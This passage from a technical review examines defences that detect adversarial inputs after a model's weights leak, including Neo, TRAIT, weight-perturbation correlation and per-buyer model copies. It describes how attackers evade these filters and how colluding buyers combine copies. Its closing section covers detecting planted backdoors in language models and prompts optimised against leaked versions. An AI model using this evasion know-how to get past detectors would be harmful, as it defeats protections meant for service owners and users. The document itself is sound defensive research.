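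At a 5% false positive rate, the filter missed about 190 of every 1,000 ensemble attacks after seven leaks, up from one or two after a single leak. The attacks' average score had fallen close to the range of ordinary pictures, whose scores reached nearly 0.5 after one leak. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would also flag more ordinary pictures.

### Counting how many leaks a service survives

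Shan and colleagues measure this decline with the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is the number of leaks the owner can recover from by deploying a replacement that resists attacks built on the leaked versions. A system with an NBR of 0 fails after the first leak.

The team counts a service as recovered if no more than 20% of targeted attacks succeed with the filter running. The first of their two reasons for this limit is that many classifiers, such as those for CIFAR10 and ImageNet, already mislabel close to 20% of ordinary inputs. That figure is about right for ImageNet, where Neo's versions mislabel 22%, but too high for CIFAR10, where they mislabel less than 9%.

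The second reason is that an attacker would need at least five attempts on average to cause one error. That may not be much of an obstacle, since an attacker with a 20% chance each time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The owner of a model used in a clinic, or in a face-recognition gate that an intruder has to fool only once, might reasonably choose a much lower limit. The definition of NBR allows this, but the published figures all use 20%.

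The table gives the average NBR, with standard deviations, at a 5% false positive rate. In each test, the attacker built the attacks using all the leaked versions together.

| Attack | CIFAR10 | Skin lesions | Face recognition | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.1 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 7.5 ± 0.6 |
| CW | 9.1 ± 0.5 | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 10.9 ± 0.7 | 9.6 ± 0.8 |
| EAD | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 0.5 | 10.0 ± 0.8 | 9.7 ± 1.0 |

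The paper's comparison with other systems gives 9.7 instead of 9.1 for CW on CIFAR10. The difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation, but it doesn't affect any conclusion.

The lowest figure, 7.1, is consistent with the filter's 81% success rate after seven leaks. If nearly every ensemble attack transfers by then and the filter misses 19% of them, the attacker's success rate is just below the 20% limit, and one more leak would probably push it above.

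CIFAR10 has the lowest NBR for every attack. The team suggests that its small images give an attack less room to overfit. The theory of Liu and colleagues is consistent with this, because for logarithmic loss the excess loss on unseen models is about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in the input. D is 3,072 for CIFAR10 and 150,528 for the skin-lesion and face tasks.

The formula gives an excess of about 219 for CIFAR10 after seven leaks, although the filter's score on that task can't exceed 2.30. The formula describes the limit of very large ensembles, so here it is useful only for predicting the direction of an effect, not its size. Larger pictures also helped only slightly in practice, with 49 times as many values raising the NBR against PGD by less than one leak.

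### What the count means for an owner

Allowing fewer false positives shortens the service's life. Against PGD, the average NBR was at least 4.1 on the four tasks at a false positive rate of 0%, and it rose to 7.0 at 4%. The 0% rate presumably means that no ordinary picture in the sample reached the threshold, so a live service would still produce some false alarms.

After one leak, the filter still catches nearly all attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so the owner doesn't have to accept thousands of false alarms from the start. Since the owner has to recalibrate after every leak anyway, it would make sense to begin with a low false positive rate and raise it only as the catch rate falls, although the paper doesn't test this.

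NBR is a number of leaks, so how long the filter lasts depends on how often leaks happen. At one leak a year, a service with an NBR of 7 would last about seven years. Fireworks AI, the model host whose customers' weights leaked, notified customers of two hacks within weeks. At that pace, a service with an NBR of 7 might last only months.

The count also applies to the service as a whole rather than to each attacker, because even a first-time intruder takes the retired versions along with the current one. An owner who patches the first vulnerability quickly may never face an attack that uses more than one version, so the team reports the single-version case separately.

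A service that has passed the 20% mark can still identify many attackers by counting flags per account. If an attacker sends five attacks from one account and the filter has an independent 81% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least four flags is about 76%. For an ordinary user who sends five pictures, each with an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least four flags is about 3 in 100,000.

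### Comparison with other defences

No earlier system had addressed repeated leaks, so Shan and colleagues adapted methods built for other purposes. Three of these methods train groups of models so that attacks transfer poorly between them. The original designs run the whole group together, so a single leak would expose every model. The team instead deployed one model at a time and switched to an unused one after each leak.

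*TRS* reduces the similarity between the models' gradients and smooths their loss surfaces. A 2021 method by Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz trains each model on attacks built from the others. Shan and colleagues also tried a variant of that method that gives each version a randomly chosen architecture and optimiser.

The fourth system plants "trapdoors", artificial weak points that attract an attacker's search and leave a recognisable signature on the resulting attack. Each version gets different trapdoors, so the owner can check a query for the signatures of the leaked versions.

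The table gives the lowest and highest NBR for each system across the four tasks and three attacks. The accuracies are for ordinary pictures.

| System | CIFAR10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | NBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRS* | 84% | 68% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | 86% | 72% | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz, randomised | 88% | 70% | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Trapdoors | 85% | 74% | 0.9 to 1.6 |
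| Neo | 91% | 79% | 7.1 to 10.9 |

An NBR below 1 means the system often failed after the first leak. Randomising the architecture and optimiser made almost no difference on average, even though different architectures usually reduce transfer. The ensemble attack may have exploited what the architectures had in common.

The trapdoors failed for a similar reason. Each trapdoor belongs to one version, so an attack fitted to several versions relies on features they share and avoids the trapdoors. The same reasoning applies to Neo, because its signal also comes from differences between versions. Neo's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the attack matching a planted pattern, since any remaining difference in fit between a leaked version and the replacement raises the score.

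The comparison is a little unfair to the three training methods, which ran without a filter. Attacks transfer less easily between their models than between Neo's, and a loss comparison could have caught some of the attacks that did transfer. A better test would give every system the same filter. The closest available result is from Ding and colleagues, who combined the filter with versions they had selected for low transfer.

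### Are stronger attacks easier to catch?

Shan and colleagues report that Neo holds out longer against stronger attacks, which is unusual for a defence. They argue that this happens because a more thorough search overfits to the leaked versions, which leaves a larger gap in loss. The evidence for this is mixed.

CW and EAD, which Ding and colleagues consider stronger than PGD, raise the NBR by 1.6 to 3.0 leaks. Both also score higher on CIFAR10 after a single leak. But the NBR depends on how many attacks transfer as well as how many the filter catches. Ding and colleagues use PGD by default because it transfers best. If CW and EAD transfer less often, Neo would survive more leaks even if the filter caught the same share of each.

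The single-leak results give the filter's success rate separately, and it was at most 0.6 percentage points higher against CW and EAD than against PGD. That gap could widen after several leaks, when the filter starts to miss more attacks. Telling the two explanations apart would require each attack's transfer rate and the filter's success rate against it at every stage.

The size of the change to the picture is better evidence. When the team let PGD change each pixel by more, the NBR rose. A larger change would normally help an attack transfer, which should lower the NBR, so better detection is the likelier cause. The result also fits the explanation that the two versions have slightly different slopes, because the difference in their losses would then grow as the attacker moves the picture farther.

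The number of search steps barely changed the NBR. On CIFAR10, the NBR against PGD was 7.3 after one step, 6.9 after 10, 7.1 after 50 and 7.1 after 100. On face recognition, it rose from 7.7 to 7.9 between 10 and 100 steps. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 in the main results. If a more thorough search were the main cause of the gap, a single step should have produced a much smaller gap and a clearly lower NBR.

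A weaker attack can be harder to detect without being more dangerous. The two weak attacks, DeepFool and SPSA, got past the filter more often than PGD did on CIFAR10, but so few of their adversarial examples transferred that the NBR stayed at 6.2 or higher.

### A second test with less favourable results

Ding and colleagues tested the filter on a sequence of eight CIFAR10 versions whose hidden data they selected to reduce transfer. For each new version, they built 1,000 ensemble PGD attacks on all earlier versions, keeping only attacks that fooled at least one of them. The last column of the table is calculated from their rounded success rates.

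| Leaks | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% | 73% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 71% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% | 61% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% | 59% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% | 65% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% | 71% |

The unrounded rates after seven leaks, 75.2% and 22.5%, put the share stopped at about 70%.

By the 20% criterion, this combination recovers from about four leaks, since the attack's success rate reaches 20% after four and 25% after five. With a 10% limit, it would recover from three. Both figures are well below the 7.1 that Shan and colleagues report for Neo alone on the same task and against the same type of attack. The success rate levels off after the fifth leak, so later leaks do the owner little additional harm.

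The first row is also surprising, since the filter stopped about 86% of the successful attacks, while Neo's own tests give 99.8% for PGD after one leak. Rounding explains some of the gap, because the true figure could be between about 77% and 93%. Selection may explain more, because only 7% of the attacks transferred, and those probably fit the replacement unusually well, which would give them low scores.

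Without the filter, attack success rose by 19 percentage points when the number of leaked versions went from one to two, and by 25 points when it went from two to four. These increases roughly match the constant gain per doubling that Liu and colleagues found, although here the model under attack changes after every leak.

Ding and colleagues also tested a more cautious attacker, who sends only attacks that fool every leaked version. Against the eighth version, the attacker's success rate rose to 84% without the filter and 28% with it. The increase was modest because over 90% of the original ensemble attacks already fooled all seven leaked versions.

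### Versions with randomly chosen hidden data

The same paper compares the selected versions with versions whose hidden data was chosen at random, as in Neo. The table shows how often ensemble attacks succeeded against the eighth version when the owner protected one label or three.

| Hidden data | Protected labels | Without the filter | With the filter | Share of successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
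| Random | 1 | 99.9% | 56.1% | 44% |
| Random | 3 | 99.4% | 49.1% | 51% |
| Selected | 1 | 75.2% | 22.5% | 70% |
| Selected | 3 | 85.8% | 27.0% | 69% |

Selecting the hidden data helped twice. Fewer attacks transferred, and the filter stopped a larger share of those that did.

Yao and colleagues show that an ensemble attack transfers better when its models are more diverse, because their disagreements keep the attack from overfitting. More varied versions therefore make each leak less useful on its own, but they let a persistent attacker who collects several leaks build a stronger ensemble. In this test, the variety helped the owner more than the attacker, at least through seven leaks.

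The results for random hidden data are hard to reconcile with Neo's original evaluation. An NBR of 7.1 implies that about 20% of PGD attacks succeed after seven leaks, but Ding and colleagues measured 56%. They conclude that the filter loses effectiveness as more versions leak.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. The 2024 paper doesn't state the filter's false positive rate, and a threshold set to keep that rate low would let more attacks through. At a false positive rate of 0%, Neo's NBR may be as low as 4.1, so attacks on Neo could also succeed far more than 20% of the time after seven leaks. The later test also used versions trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 100.

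With random hidden data, protecting three labels instead of one lowered the filtered success rate from 56% to 49%, so protecting all ten, as Neo does, might lower it further.

The two papers share three authors, and the second thanks Neo's first author, Shawn Shan, for help configuring the experiments. His help makes a faulty copy of the filter less likely. But Neo was the baseline the new method had to beat, so the team had less reason to tune it. An owner would be unwise to plan on seven recoveries until someone repeats the test with a stated false positive rate.

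### Attackers who know about the filter

So far, the attacker has ignored the filter. Someone who broke into the server would know how the filter works and would try to build attacks with a small loss difference. An attack that fits the leaked versions closely is likely to transfer to the replacement model but leaves a loss difference. Loosening the fit reduces that difference, but the attack may then not fool the replacement at all, because the attacker has only the leaked versions to work from.

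Shan and colleagues tested seven strategies for evading the filter. They assumed the attacker knows Neo's whole method and has the image generator that produced the hidden data, but does not know which hidden data the owner used.

Four of the strategies, which try to make the attack fit the leaked versions less closely, lowered the NBR by at most about 1. The other three, which alter the leaked models first, lowered it by at most about 1.7. The lowest NBR was 5.4, on CIFAR10. One strategy backfired on skin lesions, raising the NBR by 0.8 because the attacks transferred poorly.

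Of the attacks that transferred, 37% evaded the filter, a far higher rate than for ordinary PGD. But fewer than 36% of the attacks transferred, so at most about 13% of all attempts succeeded.

The defence therefore depends on a trade-off in which attacks that are better at evading the filter transfer less well between versions. The formal analysis doesn't guarantee this trade-off. An attack that relied only on weaknesses common to every possible version would transfer well and leave little gap in loss, and ensemble attacks already move in this direction as more versions leak. The hidden data can prevent this only to the extent that it changes those common weaknesses.

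The NBR figures are also upper limits in the sense that they reflect the best attacks the designers tried, and a better attack could only lower them. The team says more advanced attacks that can bypass Neo are likely, and describes the system as an initial step. Past results support that caution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later re-test that broke all thirteen defences it examined.

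Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims for detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to all changes up to a size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2, though this would take an impractical amount of computation. For 12 of 14 published detectors, he found that the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

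This argument does not directly count against Neo, because the proof concerns detectors that withstand every attack up to a given size, including attacks built with full knowledge of the deployed model. The claim for Neo is only that it catches attacks by someone who lacks the replacement's weights. That claim is weaker and more believable, but it stops applying as soon as the replacement leaks, which may be weeks before the owner finds out.

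## Do other detectors read the same signal from checkpoints or copies of a model?

Two other detectors use changes in loss between related models. *From Pixels to Trajectory* tracks an image's loss across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how the loss changes when the model's weights change slightly. Methods that trace an attack to one buyer's copy of a model use other evidence, such as the pattern of altered pixels.

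### Loss across checkpoints

TRAIT, the detector in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, requires the owner to save a checkpoint of the model's weights after every pass through the training data. It runs each incoming image through all the checkpoints and compares their outputs with that of the final, deployed model.

The true label is unknown, so TRAIT uses the final model's output instead. If the final model gives label c a probability p_K(c) and checkpoint k gives it p_k(c), the synthetic loss at checkpoint k is

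L_k = −Σ_c p_K(c) ln p_k(c).

When the final model is nearly certain of one label, this is almost the same as the checkpoint's loss for that label. Training a model for 104 passes produces a curve of 103 losses for each picture.

TRAIT assumes that the attacker has the deployed model's weights, so an attack should have a lower loss on that model than on the checkpoints. Neo assumes the opposite pattern, with a lower loss on a retired model than on the deployed one. Both methods rely on attacks having a higher loss on models that the attacker did not optimise against.

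Using the model's own output makes attacks harder to tell apart from ordinary pictures. The table shows invented values of the synthetic loss for three photographs that the final model confidently labels "mole".

| Photograph | After pass 5 | After pass 30 | After pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mole | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Hard mole | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Speckled melanoma | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

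The late checkpoints are almost the same as the final model, so they give the same answer even when it is wrong. The melanoma would stand out after pass 100 if the true label were known, because its loss for "melanoma" would be at least 3.00. Without the true label, only the early checkpoints help, and at those checkpoints the melanoma looks much like a mole that is hard to classify. On STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the team found the two groups of curves overlapped severely.

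### How TRAIT processes the curve

To separate the overlapping curves, TRAIT puts each one through three steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduces the curve to a few numbers. This should remove noise.
2. A Fourier transform converts those numbers into the strengths of different frequencies.
3. A one-class classifier, which has learned a compact region containing most benign results, flags anything outside it.

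The owner trains the autoencoder and the classifier on about 1,000 benign pictures and chooses the false positive rate in advance. Like Neo, TRAIT needs no examples of attacks.

The team tested how much each step contributes, using 2,000 CIFAR10 attacks built with BIM, an iterative method closely related to PGD. The false positive rate was 1%.

| Version of TRAIT | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Complete | 97.9% |
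| Without the autoencoder | 87.4% |
| Without the Fourier transform | 43.2% |
| Without either | 9.3% |

The raw loss curve is therefore of little use to this classifier. It is unclear why the Fourier transform helps so much, since it adds no information and acts on the compressed numbers instead of the curve. The classifier may be sensitive to the form of its input. A simpler score, such as the average loss over the first ten checkpoints, would be a useful comparison.

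Each checkpoint's full list of probabilities is also more informative than its loss. When the team gave TRAIT these lists, its detection rate on one CIFAR10 attack rose from 98.3% to 99.4%. They still chose loss because it is a single number and also works for models that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, instead of a label.

### How many attacks TRAIT caught

The table gives detection rates for ResNet-18 models at a 1% false positive rate. The FGSM (fast gradient sign method) attack takes a single step along the gradient.

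| Attack | Limit per pixel | CIFAR10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| CW | – | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The abstract of *From Pixels to Trajectory* claims more than 97% in every scenario, but the PGD results are slightly lower. Other tests gave 95.7% for an attack on a speech recogniser and 95.5% for one on a temperature forecaster.

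TRAIT easily catches DeepFool, which often got past Neo's filter. A DeepFool attack stops just past the final model's boundary between two labels. The checkpoints' boundaries are in slightly different places, so many checkpoints probably still give the original label.

Doubling the PGD limit made attacks slightly harder for TRAIT to detect, whereas a larger limit helped Neo. A larger change to the input may let PGD use features that the model learned early in training, so more checkpoints predict the wrong label.

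The real false positive rate may be higher than reported. The team calibrated TRAIT only on benign pictures that the final model classified correctly, but the STL10 model misclassifies 23% of pictures. A live service would also receive pictures that the model misclassifies, and their loss curves probably look more like those of attacks.

### What an owner needs for each method

TRAIT doesn't require a leak, so an owner can run it from the first day. It is designed to catch attacks on the deployed model itself and could therefore cover the period between a leak and its discovery, when Neo has no retired version to compare with. However, the owner must have kept the checkpoints, and anyone who downloaded a finished model has none.

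Checkpoints also take up more space. The CIFAR10 model has 103 of them, while Neo keeps seven retired versions after seven leaks. Keeping only the first ten checkpoints saves about 90% of the space but lowers the detection rate from 97.5% to 95.1% for PGD and from 98.3% to 95.9% for FGSM.

Running all the checkpoints in parallel keeps the delay short. For a VGG-16 network, the team estimates that TRAIT adds about 0.13 milliseconds to the 0.47 milliseconds the model itself takes. But the server still does more than 100 times the computation for each query.

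The more serious difference is in what each method assumes the attacker has. Neo assumes that the attacker has every model used for comparison except the replacement. TRAIT assumes that the checkpoints stay secret, and its developers consider access to them almost impossible in practice. This assumption is hard to accept if the server has been breached, because TRAIT needs the checkpoints for every query and they are likely to be stored near the deployed model.

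The team tested an attacker who has the checkpoints. This attacker looks for a picture that fools the final model while keeping its loss curve close to the original picture's. Only 3.3% of attempts succeeded when the two curves had to match closely, compared with 76% under a looser requirement. TRAIT still caught 95.2% of the successful attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.4%.

This is weak evidence of security because the team built the attacks with FGSM, which takes only one step. That gives the attacker little chance to balance two goals, and a method with many steps might do much better.

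### Loss across nearby weights

An owner without checkpoints can create slightly different models by changing the deployed model's weights. Keenan and colleagues use this mainly to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, but they also test it on adversarial examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Take many small training steps from the deployed weights using benign data. Each step adds random noise and also pulls the weights back towards their starting point, which gives a series of nearby models.
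2. Record the incoming picture's loss on every nearby model, for the label that the deployed model originally gave it. Do the same for a set of trusted pictures.
3. Calculate how strongly the incoming picture's losses correlate with those of the trusted pictures. A low correlation is suspicious.

In symbols, if ŷ is the deployed model's label for the picture x, the score is the average over trusted pictures z of

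Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w runs over the nearby sets of weights. For image classifiers, the team often averages within each class and keeps the highest result, because an ordinary picture should behave like the others in its class.

Suppose a trusted mole photograph has losses of 0.05, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.10 on four nearby models. A new mole photograph with losses of 0.06, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.12 on the same models has a correlation of almost 1 with the trusted one. For a speckled melanoma with losses of 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, the correlation is about −0.2.

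Correlation ignores the size of the losses, so this method could flag an attack even when the replacement is very confident about the wrong label, provided that the small remaining losses move differently from those of trusted pictures. Neo can't flag an attack in that case.

The theory behind it concerns which weights a prediction depends on. For small changes, the covariance of two pictures' losses is approximately

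g_xᵀ Σ g_z,

where g_x and g_z are the gradients of the losses with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how the weights vary between the nearby models. If two predictions depend on different weights, this product is close to zero.

A planted backdoor must not harm ordinary accuracy, so training tends to store it in combinations of weights that barely affect ordinary predictions. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a small digit classifier, where it took 208 directions in weight space to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones.

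This argument is weaker for adversarial examples, because nobody planted the vulnerability and an attack may rely on the same weights that the model uses for ordinary images. The evidence that the method detects such attacks is therefore mainly experimental.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the AUC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square (a black-box attack) and 0.880 for FGSM.

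All four figures come from an offline version of the detector, which needs the whole batch of test pictures at once. It maps the pictures using the correlations between all of them, then scores each one by its distance from the ten nearest trusted pictures. The team thinks this version benefits from similarities between anomalous inputs. A service that has to judge queries one at a time would lose that benefit.

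PGD was easier to detect than FGSM in this test, but TRAIT caught FGSM more often than PGD. This reversal suggests that the two detectors respond to different properties of the loss, though the test conditions differ too much to rank them.

The method is also slow. With 2,000 nearby models, it took about 120 milliseconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, in a batch of 12,000 pictures. In the team's backdoor tests, 250 models worked nearly as well, which would cut the time to about 15 milliseconds. To check a single live query, the owner would have to store hundreds of sets of weights or repeat the sampling.

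Yun and colleagues' layer-comparison detector needs no second model, so an owner could use it without a leak, checkpoints or resampled weights. But its score measures disagreement between layers, not loss, so its results don't show whether comparing losses works.

### Tracing an attack to a buyer's copy

A company that sells a model can give each buyer a slightly different copy. The differences might stop an attack built on one copy from working on another, or show which copy the attacker used.

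Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, pursue the first aim. The attacker they consider is a buyer who can thoroughly test their own copy of the model but not the victim's. For example, the owner of a self-driving car might test altered road signs on that car before placing one where other cars will pass.

The seller trains one model M and combines its output with that of a small extra component A_i, which is different for each buyer i:

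M_i(x) = (M(x) + αA_i(x)) / ‖M(x) + αA_i(x)‖₁.

The weight α sets the influence of the extra component, and the denominator makes the absolute values of the output add up to 1. The component adds steep holes and bumps to the model's prediction surface, in different places for each buyer. An attacker's search tends to end in a nearby hole, but the victim's copy has no hole there. The seller can produce many copies this way without retraining.

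Zhang and colleagues used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the labels a model returns, on a set of German traffic signs. They found that 0.5% of the attacks built on one copy also worked on another, compared with 6.5% for copies trained separately from different random seeds. These figures measure attack success, not loss, and the researchers didn't try to identify which copy an attack was built on.

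*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tries to identify which copy an attack was built on. Each copy is trained with a secret key, a mathematical limit on the values that its internal activations may take. During training, the copy learns to stay within the limit on ordinary pictures. An attack built on a copy with a different key may exceed the limit and trigger an alarm.

The alarm worked well only for some attacks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, it caught more than 95% of CW attacks when tuned to a false positive rate below 1%. PGD attacks built on another copy reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 61%, but the alarm caught only about 0.3% of them.

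To test tracing, the team built attacks on four copies, each with a different key. They trained a separate classifier on 5,000 of the attack images to recognise which copy each came from, then tested it on another 10,000. The classifier's F1 score was 0.72 for FGSM attacks and 0.40 when the test combined FGSM, DeepFool and CW. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a copy and what share of that copy's attacks it finds. Guessing among four equally common copies would give about 0.25.

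Two of the keys were nearly identical, and the classifier often confused them. The other two were more distinctive. With the three attacks combined, the classifier was right 81% of the time when it named one of these and 85% when it named the other, but it found fewer than 30% of the attacks built on the copies with those keys. A match could provide a lead for an investigation, but the lack of one would not clear a buyer.

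This classifier uses the attack image rather than loss. Neo's calculation suggests a loss-based alternative, which none of these papers tests. The seller could run each confirmed attack through every buyer's copy and see which one gives the attacker's label the lowest loss. At 5 milliseconds per copy, checking 1,000 copies would take about five seconds. Even a correct match might not identify the attacker, because someone may have stolen the copy from the buyer.

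### When buyers collude

Several buyers can combine their copies to look for an attack that works on all of them, as an ensemble attack on Neo does with several leaked versions. Zhang's copies are especially vulnerable because they all contain the same model M. An attack that avoids the holes specific to each colluding buyer's copy has to exploit a weakness in M itself, and the victim's copy has the same weakness.

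Zhang, Fang and Chang found in *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) that the attack success rate against the original design rose roughly in line with the number of colluding copies. To counter this, they made the weight α depend on the picture. It is large when M's two highest probabilities are either very close or very far apart, and almost zero in between. As an attacker changes the picture, the holes change too, making the search harder to complete.

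With this design, the success rate of a collusion attack based on DeepFool levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. In a second test, the attacker could see only labels and used up to ten copies. The success rate rose more slowly than before, but the team couldn't tell whether it would level off.

Part of the improvement may come from attacks that fail on the attacker's own copy. On CIFAR10, HopSkipJump succeeded against that copy 97.5% of the time under the original design and 44.3% under the new one. An attacker whose search method handles shifting holes better might recover some of the difference.

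Collusion would probably also make tracing harder. An attack that avoids every feature unique to one copy should fit the copies of colluders and innocent buyers about equally well. Zhang and colleagues also mention a tracing system by Fang and colleagues that gives each copy distinctive properties, so that attacks built on that copy have recognisable characteristics. That system could have the same problem if colluders search for weaknesses that all the copies share.

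### Language models

TRAIT's text experiments use classifiers, so each input still has a single label. The team trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and tested four attacks that alter the text. TRAIT detected more than 97% of the altered reviews from each attack at a 1% false positive rate.

The team also adapted a larger model, RoBERTa, by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Storing ten checkpoints of the added weights increased storage by about 5.3%. If retired versions shared one base model, an owner could keep them with similarly little extra storage, but they might be too similar for Neo's filter to work.

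A model that generates text has no single label to use for the loss, so Keenan and colleagues average the loss over the tokens (words or word fragments) of the model's own answer. They tested this on versions of Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors. The AUC was at least 0.98 in every test, but scoring took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama.

The backdoored models always answered a triggered prompt with the same hostile sentence, so the detector may have responded partly to the unusual answer. Another experiment reduces this concern by having a model judge whether sums were correct as either Alice, who adds correctly, or Bob, who always adds one to the first digit of the result. The offline version of the detector separated the two roles perfectly, even though both answer only "True" or "False".

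These tests involve triggers and roles that the model learned during training, so they don't show whether the method would detect a prompt that an attacker optimised against a leaked version.

Neo's filter would need a similar change to its score. If the replacement answers a prompt x with tokens y_1 to y_T, the owner could average the loss difference over them:

(1/T) Σ_t ln[p_old(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_new(y_t | x, y_<t)].

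Here y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. Averaging could hide a short but important difference. If an attacker optimised a prompt only to make the model start with "Yes, here is how", the two versions might differ on the first ten tokens and agree on the next 190. A difference of 0.5 on each of the first ten would average 0.025 over all 200 tokens.

Another problem is that language models often choose their answers at random, according to the probabilities. Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and an optimised prompt makes the leaked version comply with probability 0.999 and the replacement with probability 0.70. The loss difference is 0.36 if the replacement complies and −5.70 if it refuses. The average over the replacement's answers is about −1.46, even though the prompt works better on the leaked version.

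For any prompt, the average score over answers sampled from the replacement can't be above zero, because the replacement assigns its own answers at least as high a log probability, on average, as any other model does. The owner would therefore have to score each answer separately and set the threshold using the replacement's answers to benign prompts.
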